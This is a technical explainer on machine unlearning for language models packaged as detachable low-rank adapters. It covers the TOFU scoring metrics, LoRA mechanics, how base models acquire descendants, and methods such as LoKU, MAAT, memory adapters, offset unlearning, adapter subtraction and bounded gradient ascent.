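# Packaging machine unlearning as detachable low-rank adapters

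## Background: unlearning, model families and low-rank adapters

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if its training data had never contained certain material, such as one person's private details or the text of a copyrighted novel. The sure way to do this is to train a new model without the material. For a large language model, that costs far too much to repeat at every request, so researchers look for cheaper ways to alter the existing model. Most of their methods change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Others leave the weights alone and store the change in a low-rank adapter, a small separate file that a user loads alongside them. Adapters are attractive because of how people now share models. A company releases the weights of a base model, others make hundreds or thousands of models from it,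 and most of those inherit any unwanted material the base holds.

### Forget set, retain set and retrained model

A deletion request splits the training data into a forget set, whose influence must be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else and normally much larger. Training from scratch on the retain set alone gives the retrained model, which is the standard for judging unlearning. The harder it is to tell the altered model from the retrained one, the better the method has worked. The definition in *Machine Unlearning on Pre-trained Models by Residual Feature Alignment Using LoRA* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also requires the model to keep its original performance on the retained data, which rules out methods that remove the forget set's influence by wrecking the model.

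Training involves chance. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds end in different weights, so it makes no sense to demand one particular set of weights back, and the comparison has to be between probability distributions over models. Exact unlearning requires that the models coming out of the unlearning procedure have the same distribution as the models coming out of retraining. Approximate unlearning tolerates a gap. The usual way to write the gap down comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much any single record can affect a result. For every set S of possible models,

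Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same again with the two models exchanged. Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning back.

SISA, the best-known exact unlearning method, gets its guarantee from how the developer trains the model. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a sub-model on each and saves checkpoints during training. When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only the sub-model whose shard held the item. Qin and colleagues point out that the checkpoints take a great deal of storage, and that the method may not work at all for pretrained models whose developers never partitioned the data. They also note that a sharded model does not much resemble an ordinary model retrained in one piece, so whether SISA counts as exact depends on which retrained model it is compared with.

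Work on large pretrained models has therefore moved to approximate methods, few of which come with a proven ε. Checking them after the fact is hard in principle as well as in practice. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the most widely used benchmark for unlearning in language models, cites a 2022 result by Thudi and colleagues that in certain settings nobody can audit unlearning, even with the whole training trajectory. One reason is that different training samples can lead to the same network. Researchers test the model's behaviour instead.

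### How TOFU scores forgetting

With real data, nobody can say where in a web-sized corpus a model picked up a given fact. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) avoids this problem by using invented facts. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. They then fine-tuned two language models, giving them a further, shorter round of training on all 4,000 pairs. On ROUGE, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, the answers of one model, Llama-2-7B, rose from 0.36 to 0.98. The experimenter therefore knows the only source of the facts and exactly what to delete. The benchmark offers three forget sets, of 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the data, which correspond to 2, 10 and 20 authors.

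Producing the retrained model takes little compute in this design, since it is the same pretrained network fine-tuned on only the remaining authors. Real personal data mostly enters a model during pretraining, among trillions of other words, and repeating pretraining without that data to get a model for comparison is too expensive for anyone.

The main score, forget quality, is calculated from the truth ratio. For each question, the tester takes a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers written in the same form. The truth ratio is the model's average probability for the wrong answers divided by its probability for the paraphrase, adjusted for length. If the paraphrase gets 0.4 and the wrong answers average 0.1, the ratio is 0.25, and the model has evidently learnt the fact. A model that has not learnt the fact should spread its probabilities more evenly.

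The ratios over the whole forget set form one distribution for the unlearned model and another for the retrained one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and forget quality is the p-value of that test. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference, and a value below 0.05 conventionally means the models are distinguishable. Maini and colleagues obtained 0.90 when they compared two models trained on the same retain set and tested on it. They obtained about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the forget set when they compared a model trained on everything with one trained without the forget set.

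A high p-value means that the test did not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The test uses 40 questions on the 1 per cent split and 400 on the 10 per cent split, so it is more likely to miss a gap of the same size on the smaller split. Forget quality also depends only on the model's outputs, so it may not detect suppression, where a method stops a model from giving out information that its weights still hold. Maini and colleagues mention an early example, Eldan and Russinovich's attempt to unlearn Harry Potter, after which other researchers found that some of the information remained.

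The second score, model utility, measures how well the model keeps the knowledge it should retain after unlearning. It combines three measures (the probability of the right answer, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio) on each of three sets of questions, which cover the retained fictitious authors, real authors and general world facts. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so a single very low result reduces it sharply. For example, eight results of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of about 0.08.

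The first results were poor. Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, including gradient ascent, which reverses training on the forget set to make the right answers less likely. On the smallest forget set, forget quality for Llama-2-7B never rose above 0.01. On the larger sets, some runs reached high forget quality, but those models had become unusable, and one answer about an author's future plans ended in "running running running". Later methods do much better on the same test. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1 per cent split, though that split has only 40 questions. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models, and much of the work on adapters uses it.

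Two other common benchmarks are MUSE and WMDP. MUSE, which Weijia Shi and colleagues published in 2024, evaluates an unlearned model on six criteria, including verbatim recall of the deleted text and leakage of the fact that it was in the training data. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, published the same year, uses multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to test whether a method can remove a dangerous capability, whereas TOFU covers facts about individuals.

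### Low-rank adaptation

A language model consists largely of weight matrices. At each step the model multiplies a vector x, which represents the text so far, by a matrix W, and passes on the result. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry of every W, and the outcome is a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave W frozen and to train two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. The output of the layer becomes

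h = Wx + BAx.

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The developer chooses a small rank, r.

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 entries. With r = 16, B and A together have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 entries, or 0.78 per cent as many. The saving can be larger for a whole model, because the developer need not adapt every matrix. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only two of the matrices in each attention layer, which reduced the file stored for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the one shared copy of the original weights, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

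The low rank limits the changes an adapter can make. In the example, A reduces the 4,096 numbers of x to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The adapter has no effect on any component of x that A maps to zero, and such components fill 4,080 of the 4,096 dimensions. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that fine-tuning mostly makes changes of this restricted kind, and their results support this for the tasks they tried. On GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, a RoBERTa model with 0.8 million trained entries averaged 89.0, against 88.9 for the same model with all 355 million retrained. These results concern learning new tasks and don't show whether forgetting also fits into so few dimensions.

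Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the frozen one and gradually moves away from it. If both matrices began at zero, their gradients would also be zero and training would never start. Starting with BA at zero suits unlearning because the adapter's ideal contribution on the retain set is zero. In practice, a constant α/r multiplies the adapter's contribution. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this constant as controlling the magnitude of the update.

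A user who has the adapter file can either attach the adapter or merge it. Attaching means loading A and B beside W and computing both terms at every step, which adds a little computation. The file that holds W does not change, so the user can detach the adapter by running the model without the second term, which restores whatever the frozen weights could do before. Merging means computing W + BA once, storing the sum and discarding A and B. The merged matrix is the same size as W, so the model runs as fast as an ordinary one. Anyone who still has A and B can undo the merge by subtracting BA, up to rounding error, but someone who receives only the merged weights cannot. Hu and colleagues mention that merging has a drawback for companies that serve many customers at once, because one batch of requests cannot easily mix different merged adapters. With unmerged adapters, the server can pick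 one for each request.

Both practices are common. *Pramana* (2026), which fine-tuned language models on a classical Indian system of logic, published each result both as a small adapter, which needs the base model to run, and as a complete merged model, with compressed versions for ordinary computers. Attaching adapters at run time is also routine in commercial image generation, according to *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026). In one service's log of 68,195 processing records, 22.3 per cent loaded at least one adapter and 1.6 per cent loaded several, up to a maximum of six.

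An adapter is a correction to one particular W. On other weights it has a different effect, or fails to load because the shapes differ. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) searched the Hugging Face Hub, the largest public repository of models, for adapters to two families of base models and drew 40 at random for each. Only 6 of the 80 passed the checks. The most common fault, in 66 per cent of those that loaded, was that the adapter belonged to a different base from the one the researchers had specified, sometimes just another version of the same model. Most of the mismatched adapters presumably work on their proper base.

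### How a base model acquires descendants

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected the records of all 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face as of 3 February 2026 and used their tags to work out which model was derived from which, producing a network of 685,139 models.

| Kind of model | How its maker gets it | Number |
|---|---|---|
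| Base | Trains it without a listed parent | 61,386 |
| Fine-tune | Updates the parent's weights on new data | 243,502 |
| Adapter | Trains small modules beside the parent's frozen weights | 270,177 |
| Quantised copy | Stores the parent's weights at lower numerical precision | 124,908 |
| Merged model | Combines the weights of several models, with no further training | 14,455 |

The five figures add up to more than the whole network, so some models seem to fall under more than one heading, and the figures are not shares of the total. A "merged model" here is a blend of several models. This differs from a model with its own adapter merged in, whose file is like that of any other fine-tune. The number of quantised copies is also uncertain because, as *Learning From the Best* (2026) notes, Hugging Face has no single flag for them, so anyone counting has to rely on tags and file names.

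A model's descendants can have descendants of their own. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) trace the family of IBM's language model Granite 3.1. The base had 18 direct descendants, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantised copies. Two of the fine-tunes had further descendants, and the family had 146 models besides the base, over five generations. Some lineages on the Hub run to nearly 40 generations.

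All these counts are too low. Laufer and colleagues could include only relationships that uploaders had logged, and Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30 per cent of models on Hugging Face name a parent. Companies and laboratories also keep many more models private. Horwitz and colleagues point out that a model implicitly inherits its ancestors' training data, which is the consequence that matters most for unlearning. A model fine-tuned to answer medical questions still contains in its weights whatever the base model learned about a person who now wants to be forgotten.

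Suppose the developer of the base deletes that material and replaces the old weights with new ones. Anyone who downloads the base afterwards gets the new version, but the developer can't change the copies people already have. Fine-tunes, blends and quantised copies are also complete files computed from the old weights, so their makers would have to remake them from the new ones. Adapters are a partial exception. An adapter's listing names its base, so a user who downloads the base again gets the new weights, but the adapter was trained on the old ones.

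The number of copies is large, but nobody knows it exactly. *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts the downloads of a single small model, Qwen3-0.6B, at 108 million by 23 May 2026. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, so the number of separate copies is far lower. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, count at most one download per user per day and still reach 2.2 billion for 851,000 models up to August 2025. Many of those users did not download from the original developer. Among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models in quantised form, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4 per cent, followed by DeepSeek at 9.6 per cent.

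A licence could in principle oblige everyone downstream to adopt a corrected base, but that obligation would probably disappear over a few generations of derived models. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence differed between parent and descendant in about 15 per cent of the cases they observed, and that the changes tended to be from restrictive to permissive terms, sometimes in apparent breach of the original licence.

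A forgetting adapter is a low-rank adapter trained to make a model stop producing the forget set. Distributing one would mean sending far less data, 35 megabytes instead of 350 gigabytes in the GPT-3 example, and the owner of a fine-tune might be able to load it without redoing any training. The other obstacle would remain, because the owner of every copy would still have to hear of the adapter, download it and choose to run it.

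## What counts as a detachable forgetting adapter

A forgetting adapter can serve a whole family of models only if it works with weights that have already been released. This requirement leads to a definition with three conditions.

1. The developer leaves the base weights exactly as released.
2. The forgetting lives in a separate file of trained matrices, which the model's layers use along with their own weights.
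3. Running the model without that file gives back the original model, which still knows the forget set.

The condition about the original model doesn't follow from the other two, because the base model may never have held the unwanted knowledge. A model can learn a fact through an adapter, and a developer can then train that same adapter to forget it. Removing the adapter leaves a model that never knew the fact, so detaching completes the forgetting instead of undoing it.

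In *Knowledge Externalization*, a paper on models that handle images as well as text, Li, You and colleagues (2026) count reversibility as an advantage. They argue that privacy regulations require data management to be auditable and reversible, and that permanent changes to the weights conflict with this. But a person who asks a company to erase their data presumably wants the erasure to be permanent.

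*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a method that fits the definition. It inserts a matrix U after the feed-forward networks, which earlier research links to factual knowledge, in selected layers. If a network outputs h, the rest of the model receives Uh instead. U starts as the identity matrix, so the model's computation is unchanged at first. Training alters only U, so removing U restores the original model. In the standard version U is not low-rank, so a file of such matrices would be much larger than a LoRA file, but the method also has a LoRA version.

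### Training with LoRA and shipping an adapter

Training an unlearning update with LoRA doesn't always produce a detachable adapter, because the researchers may merge the update into the base weights. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes merging as a simple last step. The owner of every descendant model would then have to replace its full set of weights. Benchmark scores can't distinguish a merged update from a separate adapter, since Wx + BAx and (W + BA)x are equal up to rounding, so a reader has to check what the researchers released.

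*MLUBench* (2026), a benchmark for repeated unlearning in models that handle images and text, includes a method called LUMoE that merges adapters at run time. LUMoE still meets the definition, because the base stays intact and the adapters exist as separate files. It keeps two models in memory, the original LLaVA and a full copy. When a request calls for an adapter, the software merges that adapter into the copy and uses the copy to answer. All other requests go to the original.

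### LoKU: an adapter that fits only an altered base

Cha and colleagues' method, LoKU (Low-rank Knowledge Unlearning), is harder to classify. They developed it because ordinary LoRA did badly at forgetting. They tried to remove 32 passages, each 200 tokens (word fragments) long, from GPT-Neo language models of three sizes. The passages came from a collection known to be easy to extract from such models. They counted an attempt as successful if, within 20 passes over the data, the model reproduced the passages less well than text it had never seen.

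Ordinary LoRA with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with normal training on the retain set, often missed that target. Training longer or faster reached it but damaged the model's other abilities. On the largest model, with 2.7 billion weights, a rank-16 adapter raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.4 to 61.1 on general text. Training all the weights with the same objective raised it only to 17.9. Hu and colleagues had shown that a model can learn new tasks through a low-rank change, and these results suggest that forgetting through one is harder, at least from the usual starting point.

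LoKU therefore changes both the initialisation and the training loss. Its initialisation, FILA, aims to put the parts of W that matter most to the forget set into the adapter before training begins.

For every entry of W, the developer computes the average squared gradient of the model's loss on the forget set, a quantity called the empirical Fisher information. A large value means that a small change to the entry would noticeably change the model's predictions there. The developer computes the same quantity on the retain set and divides the first by the second. Entries with a high ratio matter to the forget set and not much to anything else. To keep the next step cheap, FILA gives each row of W a single weight, the square root of the sum of that row's ratios. If D is the diagonal matrix of these weights, the developer takes the singular value decomposition of DW, which splits it into components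 ordered by size, and keeps the r largest:

DW ≈ USVᵀ, B\* = D⁻¹US^½, A\* = S^½Vᵀ.

The product B\*A\* is then the best rank-r approximation to W, with the rows weighted by importance. The developer uses B\* and A\* as the initial adapter and subtracts their product from the base:

W\* = W − B\*A\*.

At the start of training, the model computes W\* + B\*A\*, which equals W, so its behaviour hasn't changed. But FILA starts with a large adapter, B\*A\*, that has been subtracted from the base, whereas an ordinary LoRA adapter starts at zero and leaves the base intact.

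For example, suppose each matrix is a single number, with W = 5 and B\*A\* = 2, so W\* = 3. Training then moves the adapter's product from 2 to −0.5, so the unlearned model is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Detaching the adapter gives 3, which is neither the original model nor the unlearned one. Attaching it to the released base gives 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, which is also wrong, and the software gives no warning because the shapes match. The adapter produces the unlearned model only when added to W\*, and distributing W\* with it means distributing a full-size model again.

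A little algebra repairs this. If B′ and A′ are the matrices after training, the unlearned weights are

W\* + B′A′ = W + (B′A′ − B\*A\*).

The bracket has rank at most 2r, so the developer can write it as one ordinary adapter by placing B′ and −B\* side by side and stacking A′ on A\*. That adapter attaches to the released W, and detaching it restores W. The file is twice as large but still small. LoKU as Cha and colleagues describe it fails the definition, but its result is easy to repackage in a form that meets it.

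The repackaging seems worthwhile because the FILA initialisation helps. With LoKU's loss on the 2.7-billion-weight model, an ordinary rank-16 adapter needed 17.8 passes on average and left perplexity at 22.2, while one initialised with FILA needed 10.3 passes and left perplexity at 16.0. Changing all the weights with the same loss still gave a better perplexity, 10.7. Cha and colleagues also found that adapters on the attention layers alone were not enough to meet the forgetting target, and that adding them to the feed-forward networks greatly raised the success rate.

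On TOFU, LoKU sometimes made the model forget too much. When Cha and colleagues removed 10 per cent of the authors from Llama-2-7B at rank 8 or 16, forget quality peaked and then fell as training continued, because a model that avoids an answer too strongly also differs from a retrained one. Outside a benchmark, there is no retrained model to compare against when deciding when to stop training.

### MAAT: forgetting inside the adapter that taught the facts

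*MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) keeps the base model frozen and never merges the adapter. But detaching the adapter doesn't restore the forget set, because those facts came from the adapter.

Their interest was in questions beginning with "why", which make up only 1.2 per cent of TOFU and whose long answers are harder to remove. They built a benchmark of 5,000 questions, divided equally among who, what, when, where and why, and taught the facts to two small models, Llama 3.2-3B and Gemma 3-4B, through a LoRA adapter. MAAT then works on that adapter's A and B in three phases:

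- It applies gradient ascent to the forget set, first removing from each update the part that would damage the retain set.
- It looks for the rank dimensions (a column of B with the matching row of A) that respond most strongly to the forget set. It sets some of them to zero and subtracts a multiple of others.
- It trains on the retain set to repair the damage, with an added term that discourages the forgotten answers from returning.

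According to a judge model, Llama omitted the correct answer in 77.4 per cent of its replies to forget-set questions and included it in 71.6 per cent of its replies to retain-set questions. For Gemma, the figures were 64.0 and 61.8 per cent.

One of the baselines, adapter negation, subtracts the whole adapter. By MAAT's formula, this sets B to zero and leaves only the frozen base model. On Llama, it forgot 99.8 per cent of the forget set and kept 0.4 per cent of the retain set, apparently because the retained facts were stored in the same adapter. On Gemma, it forgot 82.0 per cent and kept 25.0 per cent, perhaps because the base model could already answer some of the questions.

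So complete forgetting was available from the start, and MAAT tests whether a developer can delete some of an adapter's contents while keeping the rest. A company might need this if it fine-tuned an adapter on its customer records and one customer then asked for their data to be deleted. But unlike the developer of a base model, the company could train the adapter again without that customer's records. This is exact unlearning, and it takes a fine-tuning run instead of a pretraining run. MAAT therefore has to use less compute than retraining the adapter, as well as beat the other approximate methods on quality.

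The experiment provides much less evidence about knowledge held in the base model. MAAT finds its targets by scoring the rank dimensions of the adapter that carried the facts. A fact from pretraining has no such adapter, and nothing confines it to a few known dimensions of a few matrices. Facts planted through an adapter can also be easy to lose. In *Cheap Forgetting*, Pandey fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA on text containing 100 planted 16-digit numbers, then scaled the adapter down. At full strength the model reproduced 97 per cent of the numbers. At half strength it reproduced none, and its prediction error on other text fell back to the base model's level. Random digits are probably easier to lose than facts, but the model lost these without any unlearning method.

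A fairer test would merge the implanted adapter into the weights W before unlearning, so that a new forgetting adapter has to counteract knowledge stored in W. Even that test would be generous, because the planted change is a low-rank matrix BA. An adapter equal to −BA would have the same rank and cancel the change exactly, although it would also remove the facts meant to be retained. Nobody knows whether an equally compact correction exists for what a model learned in pretraining.

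TOFU has a weaker form of the same limitation. Its facts also enter by fine-tuning, but Maini and colleagues put them into the model's own weights. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* separates benchmarks that fine-tune the material in before removing it (TOFU and MUSE) from those that target what pretrained models already know (WMDP and RWKU, a benchmark about prominent people). Showing that a forgetting adapter can remove knowledge from a released base model requires evidence from the second kind.

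### Memory adapters: removing a module to forget

A developer can also reverse the design and put what the model learns from each document, instead of the forgetting, into a detachable part. *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs* (Grimes, Kuo and colleagues) proposes an adapter that confines the update from each training sequence to its own small set of parameters. In ordinary fine-tuning, each document changes all the trained parameters, so no one can later separate out its contribution. With a memory adapter, the developer unlearns a document by switching off its set. This requires no further training, so the tenth deletion takes no more compute than the first, and the developer can remove any combination of documents. A server can include a document for one user's query and exclude it for another's in the same batch.

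Grimes and colleagues describe the results on TOFU as "empirically strong". TOFU suits the design because all the facts to be deleted enter the model during a fine-tuning run that the researchers control from its first step. The work is also at an early stage. Grimes and colleagues presented it as a talk at ICML's *The Second Workshop on the Impact of Memorization on Trustworthy Foundation Models* (2026), which accepted papers of up to four pages and published no formal proceedings.

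Losing the file for a forgetting adapter restores the knowledge it suppressed. A memory adapter stores the knowledge itself, so destroying every copy of the file removes it. That is a considerable advantage for anyone who needs the deletion to last, but the developer has to separate the documents during training, because no later step can separate what the weights have already learned together. For the same reason, the design can't help with base models already released.

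Two projects prepare for unlearning during pretraining. One, *Memorization Sinks* (2025), gives each training sequence an identifier that activates the same small group of neurons whenever the sequence appears. Those neurons tend to absorb what is peculiar to the sequence, while the rest of the network learns what sequences have in common. The researchers trained models with about a billion parameters this way and could then remove memorised text by dropping the special neurons, without fine-tuning. They mostly tested dropping all of these neurons at once and left deleting chosen sequences to future work.

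AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) works with categories of dangerous knowledge instead of single documents. Its method, GRAM, directs what the model learns about each category into a separate module that an operator can switch on or off for each user. In research it calls preliminary, AE Studio tested models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found evidence that a model with one module off behaves approximately like a model trained without that category of data. Developers can list hazardous subjects before training, but they can't predict who will ask for deletion.

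Even a well-planned module may not be fully removable if training continues after it is added. Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, considers a model that first learns a skill, then some private memories, and then, in a safety phase, to refuse requests connected with those memories. Subtracting the memory update afterwards doesn't produce the model that would have existed without it, because the safety training started from weights that contained the memories, and this affected what it changed. The same problem arises if someone keeps training the base while a forgetting adapter is attached. Detaching the adapter then leaves weights that no one has run before instead of the original model.

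### Filters, prompts and companion models

Output filters and system prompts can also make a model withhold information without changing its weights, and removing them restores the original model, as detaching an adapter does. They fall outside the definition because they act on the text going in or coming out and don't change the computation in the model's layers. An output filter is a program that checks the model's answer before the user sees it and blocks anything in the forget set. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes a version that looks up the forbidden content and blocks specific tokens in the answer. A system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation, and it can instruct the model not to discuss a person or a book. *Rethinking Memory in LLM based Agents* (2025) treats such changes to the input as a separate class from methods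 that add parameters.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) presents a method that is closer to an adapter, because it changes the computation inside the model. It shifts the activations of one layer while the model runs. The method needs no training, since the researchers choose the layer and the strength of the shift by trying a range of settings, so there are no trained matrices to distribute.

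Companion models come closer still in what they store, since they do consist of trained weights. In *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), Huang and colleagues start with two identical copies of a small language model and train one of them to forget. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The method runs all three models and corrects the large one's scores by the difference between the small ones:

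corrected score = large model's score + α × (score after unlearning − score before unlearning).

Suppose the forget set includes an author's birthplace, and the large model scores the right city at 6 and a wrong one at 4. If these were the only candidates, the right city would have a probability of 88 per cent. Unlearning lowers the small model's score for the right city from 5 to 2 and leaves its score for the wrong city unchanged. With α = 1, the same change lowers the large model's score for the right city from 6 to 3, and the city's probability falls to 27 per cent.

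Huang and colleagues report that this matches, and sometimes beats, direct fine-tuning of the large model on both forgetting and utility. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* criticises the method for training its small model with the usual unlearning losses, which can severely damage a model. The paper's own method, ULD, trains a single assistant to remember the forget set and forget the retain set, then subtracts the assistant's scores from the large model's. On a retain-set question, the assistant should score all the candidates about equally, so the subtraction should barely change the large model's output.

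Companion models must share the large model's vocabulary, but unlike an adapter, they don't have to match the shapes of its matrices, so one pair could in principle correct descendants of different sizes. However, both companions must run for every token. Two companions of one billion weights each add very roughly 29 per cent to the computation of a seven-billion-weight model, and 3 per cent to that of a model ten times larger. Companions need the large model's full scores but not its weights, so a customer could in principle apply them to a proprietary model over the internet. Huang and colleagues note that providers of such models have begun to restrict access to those scores.

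## How a forgetting adapter is trained

Training a forgetting adapter starts like any other LoRA run, but the hard part is choosing an objective. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model toward a known correct answer and can stop when the model produces it. For forgetting, the correct answer is whatever a model retrained without the data to be forgotten would produce, which is unknown outside a benchmark. Methods differ mainly in the target they use instead.

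### Learning the forget set and subtracting it

One approach is to train an ordinary adapter on the forget set, which makes the model better at reproducing it, and then subtract the adapter from the model. *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea and credits it to *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which combined trained adapters by adding and subtracting them.

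Subtracting the adapter changes the layer's output from Wx + BAx to Wx − BAx. To save this change in the adapter file, the developer reverses the sign of every number in either B or A. Reversing both leaves an adapter that still teaches the forget set, because (−B)(−A) = BA. The mistake is easy to make because negating an ordinary weight update does mean reversing every number in it.

The reason to expect forgetting comes from a first-order approximation. If L is the model's loss on the forget set and Δ = BA is a small change to the weights, then

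L(W + Δ) ≈ L(W) + ⟨∇L, Δ⟩,

where the last term multiplies the gradient and the change entry by entry and adds up the results. Training finds a Δ that makes this term negative. Using −Δ reverses its sign, so the loss goes up and the forget set becomes less likely.

The approximation is reliable only for small changes, which may not make the model forget enough. Xie and colleagues began their main tests, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by subtracting adapters at three or five times full strength. The adapter also learns whatever helps to predict the forget set, including grammar and format, so subtracting it damages those abilities too.

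In one test, they tried to remove the model's ability to pick out people's names in a passage without affecting its ability to pick out organisations, places, dates and concepts. Subtracting one adapter at five times its strength reduced the F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1) for people from 0.54 to 0.25, but it also reduced the score for organisations from 0.45 to 0.26 and for dates from 0.72 to 0.47.

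They therefore alternate between repair and forgetting. With the first adapter subtracted, they train a second on the retain set and add it, then train a third on the forget set and subtract it, and so on:

W − μ₀F₀ + (λ₁R₁ − μ₁F₁) + (λ₂R₂ − μ₂F₂) + …

Each F is the product BA of an adapter trained on the forget set, each R is the corresponding product for an adapter trained on the retain set, and the developer chooses the strengths μ and λ. After three rounds, the score was 0.14 for people, 0.52 for organisations and 0.70 for dates.

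The repair can bring back some of what the subtraction removed. In a test on toxic language, the first subtraction reduced the toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.73 to 0.34. Adding the retain adapter at 0.3 strength raised it to 0.47, and a final small subtraction lowered it to 0.30. Xie and colleagues choose the strengths by rule. For example, each retain adapter must restore at least 95 per cent of the utility score from the start of the round. They acknowledge that finding values that satisfy the rules takes trial and error.

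Results were weaker for removing the ability to write code while keeping mathematics. The share of programming problems solved fell from 69.3 to 0.3 per cent, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also fell, from 74.4 to 65.1 per cent. A single subtraction of an adapter trained on existing human-written solutions did almost as well, leaving 1.9 per cent on the programming problems and 65.2 per cent on GSM8K. Coding and mathematics may share too much inside the model for subtraction to separate them.

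Xie and colleagues also had the model write its own forget set. They searched for prompts that drew out varied and relevant examples, then trained the forget adapter on the results. This helps a developer who no longer has the data or isn't allowed to keep it. It also seems to damage the model less. In single subtractions matched for toxicity, perplexity was 10.4 with an adapter trained on outside text and 7.8 with one trained on the model's own replies to the same prompts. This may be because the model's own text contains less that is new to it, so the adapter learns fewer unrelated things.

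The sum above leaves W unchanged, so a developer can ship it as a detachable adapter. Three rounds produce seven adapters, which the developer can stack into one with up to seven times the rank. The seven adapters only work as intended together, because each was trained with the earlier ones in place.

### Gradient ascent and why it runs away

The developer can skip the subtraction and train the adapter directly to reduce the likelihood the model assigns to the forget set. Gradient difference does this while also training normally on the retain set. It performed poorly with LoRA in Cha and colleagues' tests, possibly because of the form of its loss.

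The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so it has no upper limit. Reducing p from 1 to 0.01 raises the loss by 4.6, and reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises it by another 4.6. The second step hardly changes what a user sees, but it improves the training objective as much as the first.

The gradient doesn't fade either. With respect to the model's output scores, it equals p − e, where p is now the whole list of probabilities and e is a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. In ordinary training, p approaches e and the gradient shrinks to zero. In gradient ascent, the probability moves to some other token and the gradient approaches a fixed length of about 1.4, so each step still pushes at full strength after the model has forgotten.

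*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simple feed-forward network, the loss can grow without limit only if the output scores do. Those scores are the last weight matrix times the activations entering it, so if the activations stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit. Otherwise, the gradients grow. The paper also proves that, under further assumptions, the growth spreads to earlier layers.

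The proof doesn't transfer directly to adapters, because a LoRA run usually leaves the last matrix frozen and most language models normalise the activations that enter it, which together limit how large the scores can get. The experiments are better evidence. Garg and colleagues trained rank-4 adapters on Phi-1.5B, a small language model, to forget 10 per cent of TOFU's authors. With gradient difference, the gradients in the feed-forward layers reached about 100,000 within 1,000 steps. The adapters in the attention layers grew much less.

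Their remedy is to limit the adapter's entries by replacing BAx with sin(ωBA)x in the feed-forward layers, where ω = 100 and the sine acts separately on each entry. No entry of the resulting matrix can exceed 1 in absolute value, however large B and A become. If B starts at zero, the adapter still has no effect at first, because the sine of zero is zero.

With this change, the gradients stayed between about 10 and 100. On the 10 per cent split, forget quality was 0.94 and model utility was 0.52, the same as before unlearning. Gradient difference with ordinary LoRA had a forget quality of about 10⁻¹⁵ and a utility of 0.28. In the extraction test from the LoKU experiments, on GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights, perplexity was 10.9 with the sine version, 14.7 with LoKU and 31.8 with ordinary LoRA.

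ME+GD, another method in the same comparison, works without the sine. It trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set and to answer normally on the retain set. The model can reach an even spread, so training has a point at which to stop. With an ordinary rank-4 adapter, ME+GD achieved a forget quality of 0.79 and the same utility of 0.52. Both methods did well on a split this large, and the gap between their forget quality scores probably matters less than their distance from 10⁻¹⁵.

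The sine method removed too much when Garg and colleagues tested it on MUSE, using Llama-2-7B and BBC news articles. On questions about the deleted articles, the unlearned model scored only 5.2, while the retrained model scored 33.1, presumably because some answers can be guessed or learned elsewhere. On questions about the retained articles, the unlearned model scored 42.1 and the retrained model 55.0.

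They also ran the method on Llama-3.1-70B. For the 10 per cent split, they report a forget quality of 0.42 to 0.48 in their table but 0.85 to 0.92 in their text. Even the lower range means the test found no difference from the retrained model.

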